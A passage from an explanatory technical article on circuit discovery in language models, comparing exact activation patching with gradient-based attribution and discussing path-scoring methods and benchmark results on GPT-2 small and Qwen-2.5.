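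They rank paths without using effect size. They apply an existing pruning method to many small groups of prompts and to two altered versions of each prompt, designed to remove the skill. A path's score is the share of cases in which it appears in the circuit for the original prompt but not in the circuit for either altered version. A path that makes a modest contribution on every prompt can therefore outrank one that makes a large contribution on a few. Errors in the pruning also affect the scores, since a path that the pruning always removes scores zero.

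In Chen and colleagues' main test, removing between 325 and 622 skill paths from the circuit almost always changed the model's answer, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect. This is good evidence that the skill paths matter. It does not show that they are enough to produce the answer, and the researchers say they are not, because the model also relies on background information and on the last token alone.

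### What exact scores would fix

Saturation and curvature cause errors in estimating a component's effect. Patching the component and rerunning the model avoids both because it measures the model's real response. It also corrects the error that GradDrop addresses, giving the example component its true effect of +1 instead of 0.1. However, that +1 is the sum of a direct route worth +10 and an indirect one worth −9, so finding those routes requires scoring them separately.

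Cancellation across positions would also remain, as would the choice between ranking by signed or absolute score. Interactions between the parts the experimenter selects, such as the interaction of 6 in the squaring example, would remain too. Zhang and Wang note that their correction also leaves out such terms, because the number of calculations needed to measure them grows with the square of the number of components.

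The comparisons in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* support this division. On the name task in GPT-2 small, circuits based on exact patching scores quickly recovered more than 80% of the behaviour, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% when they used the logit difference, so better estimates would help there. When the model instead completed phrases such as "diamonds, and other", a circuit based on averaged gradients recovered the whole behaviour with 2,000 edges, and neither circuit based on exact scores did as well. The researchers warn that the gradient-based circuit may have succeeded by missing important heads that oppose the answer.

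Brunello and colleagues report a larger reversal in benchmark results. On the name task in GPT-2 small, exact edge patching had a CMD of 0.02, compared with 0.03 for averaged gradients. In Qwen-2.5, exact patching had a CMD of 0.49 and averaged gradients 0.01. The scores don't show why, and the smaller sample of prompts used for exact patching, the slower method, could be part of the reason. But an exact score measures the effect of changing one edge while the rest of the model stays intact, whereas a circuit keeps a few edges and replaces nearly everything else.
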